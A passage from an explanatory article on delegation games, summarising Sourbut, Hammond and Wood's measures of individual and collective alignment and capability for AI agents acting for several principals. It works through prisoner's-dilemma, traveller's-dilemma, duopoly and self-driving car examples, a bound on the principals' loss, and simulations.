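If the seller is honest and has a cost of 70, a buyer who values the item at 100 should tell the agent that it is worth 70. Reporting a cost of 80 is likewise reasonable for the seller if the buyer is honest. But if both misreport, there is no deal, and the two users lose a trade worth 30 between them.

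Real agents do not have to follow such a rule, so a low reported value helps only if it changes how the agent bargains. Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments, in which truthful instructions were often not the best ones, are consistent with this. An upper limit on the price is also a stronger commitment when the agent can't ask its user to raise it. If the seller's agent suspects that the buyer would raise the limit from 70 to 90 if asked, it has a good reason to hold out for a higher price.

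### Why perfectly aligned agents can still produce a bad result

What is best for one user against the others may be bad for the users as a group. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), study the group's result when each of several principals has one agent and only the agents act. They use four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is 1 if an agent ranks all outcomes, including lotteries, as its principal does, and 0 if it ranks them in the opposite order.
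- Individual capability is the share of the available range of payoffs that an agent secures, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is 1 if all the agents have the same preferences, and falls as their preferences move away from the group's average.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents improve on the worst equilibrium, relative to the best result they could reach together.

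To compare preferences, they first shift and rescale every utility function to a standard form, so that the alignment measures do not depend on the arbitrary units that caused problems for the weight λ.

Suppose each of two agents can reserve one appointment for its user or hoard several. If both reserve one, each user gets 0.99. If both hoard, each gets 0.01. If only one hoards, its user gets 1 and the other gets 0. Hoarding is better for each user whatever the other agent does, so two perfectly aligned and capable agents both hoard, and each user gets 0.98 less than if both agents had reserved one appointment. Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma of this kind to prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the full range of payoffs.

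Nearly identical interests are not enough either. The proof uses the traveller's dilemma, in which each agent names one of 99 amounts from 0.01 to 0.99. If the amounts are equal, both users get that amount. Otherwise, the user whose agent named the lower amount gets that amount plus 0.02, and the other user gets the lower amount minus 0.01. The two users' payoffs never differ by more than 0.03. But each agent gains by naming an amount just below the other's, and in the only equilibrium both name 0.01.

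Commitment solves most of this problem. If one agent publicly commits to 0.99, the other's best reply is 0.98, and the users get 0.97 and 1. The agents' interests are almost the same, so the loss in the simultaneous game comes from their inability to commit.

Agents that are perfectly aligned and cooperate perfectly can still choose a plan that gives their users a lower total. Suppose two agents choose between a plan that gives their users 2 and 0 and a plan that gives them 0 and 6. The second plan has the higher total. But if the first agent's utility is five times its user's and the second agent's equals its user's, the agents' own totals are 10 and 6, so agents that maximise the sum of their own utilities choose the first plan. Both agents are still perfectly aligned, because rescaling doesn't change anyone's preferences. Sourbut and colleagues prove only that such agents reach a point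 on the Pareto frontier, which may not be the point with the highest total for the users.

### The bound on the principals' loss

Their main theorem combines these problems. The principals' loss is the gap between the highest average utility available to them and the average they get. It is at most the sum of

- (4K/n) × Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ), for misalignment,
- r × (W₀ − Wₑ), for individual mistakes,
- r × (1 − CC) × (W∗ − W₀), for failure to cooperate,
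- a remainder, for agents that weigh the principals differently than the principals' own utilities do.

Here n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is agent i's individual alignment and CC is collective capability. Mᵢ measures the strength of principal i's preferences, K depends on how one measures the distance between utility functions, and r converts the agents' utility into the principals'. W∗ is the agents' highest possible average utility, W₀ is their lowest average utility in any Nash equilibrium, and Wₑ is the lowest average they might reach given their mistakes. The remainder is zero if the agents have identical preferences or if the conversion rate is the same for every pair.

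In the duopoly with profit-maximising agents, only the third term is left. Each firm would earn 18 if both produced 3 but earns 16 in equilibrium, so the bound is 2(1 − CC). If the agents have no ability to cooperate, each owner loses exactly 2.

An agent's mistakes can do much more damage when it interacts with other agents than when it acts alone. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only exact equilibrium is ideal for everyone, but if each agent falls slightly short of its best response, the result can be almost the worst possible. The second term of the bound is then large, however small the mistakes are.

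The extended version of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives an example with two self-driving cars. Each car can take the motorway or the beachfront road, and both suffer from congestion if they choose the same one. The first car's alignment with its passenger is only 1/3, because it favours the motorway more than the passenger does. The second car's is 5/6, and their collective alignment is 1/3. In the only equilibrium, both cars take the motorway and the passengers' payoffs total 5, but they would total 10 if the first car took the beachfront road. When the cars' individual capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and their collective capability is 0.5, the passengers' total loss is between 0.875 and 4.5.

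#### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues also varied one measure at a time in simulated games while holding the others at 0.9. At each step they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, but the bound became looser.

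In another 100,000 simulated games, the agents' utilities gave more weight to some principals than to others. Principals could then lose welfare even when their agents were perfectly aligned and reached the agents' best joint result. In practice, one would also have to estimate the measures from observed behaviour. Tests on 100 random games of various sizes showed that alignment is much easier to estimate than capability, because agents with fixed abilities may never reveal the better outcomes they missed.

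Random games are weak evidence of how often real agents will face a prisoner's dilemma. The bound is only an upper limit, so less alignment doesn't always mean a worse result. In the price game, both owners gained from agents that were slightly misaligned with profit. Customers lost, but the bound leaves out their welfare because they had no agent in the game. For the same reason, high collective capability is good when the agents share a road but harmful to customers when they set prices.
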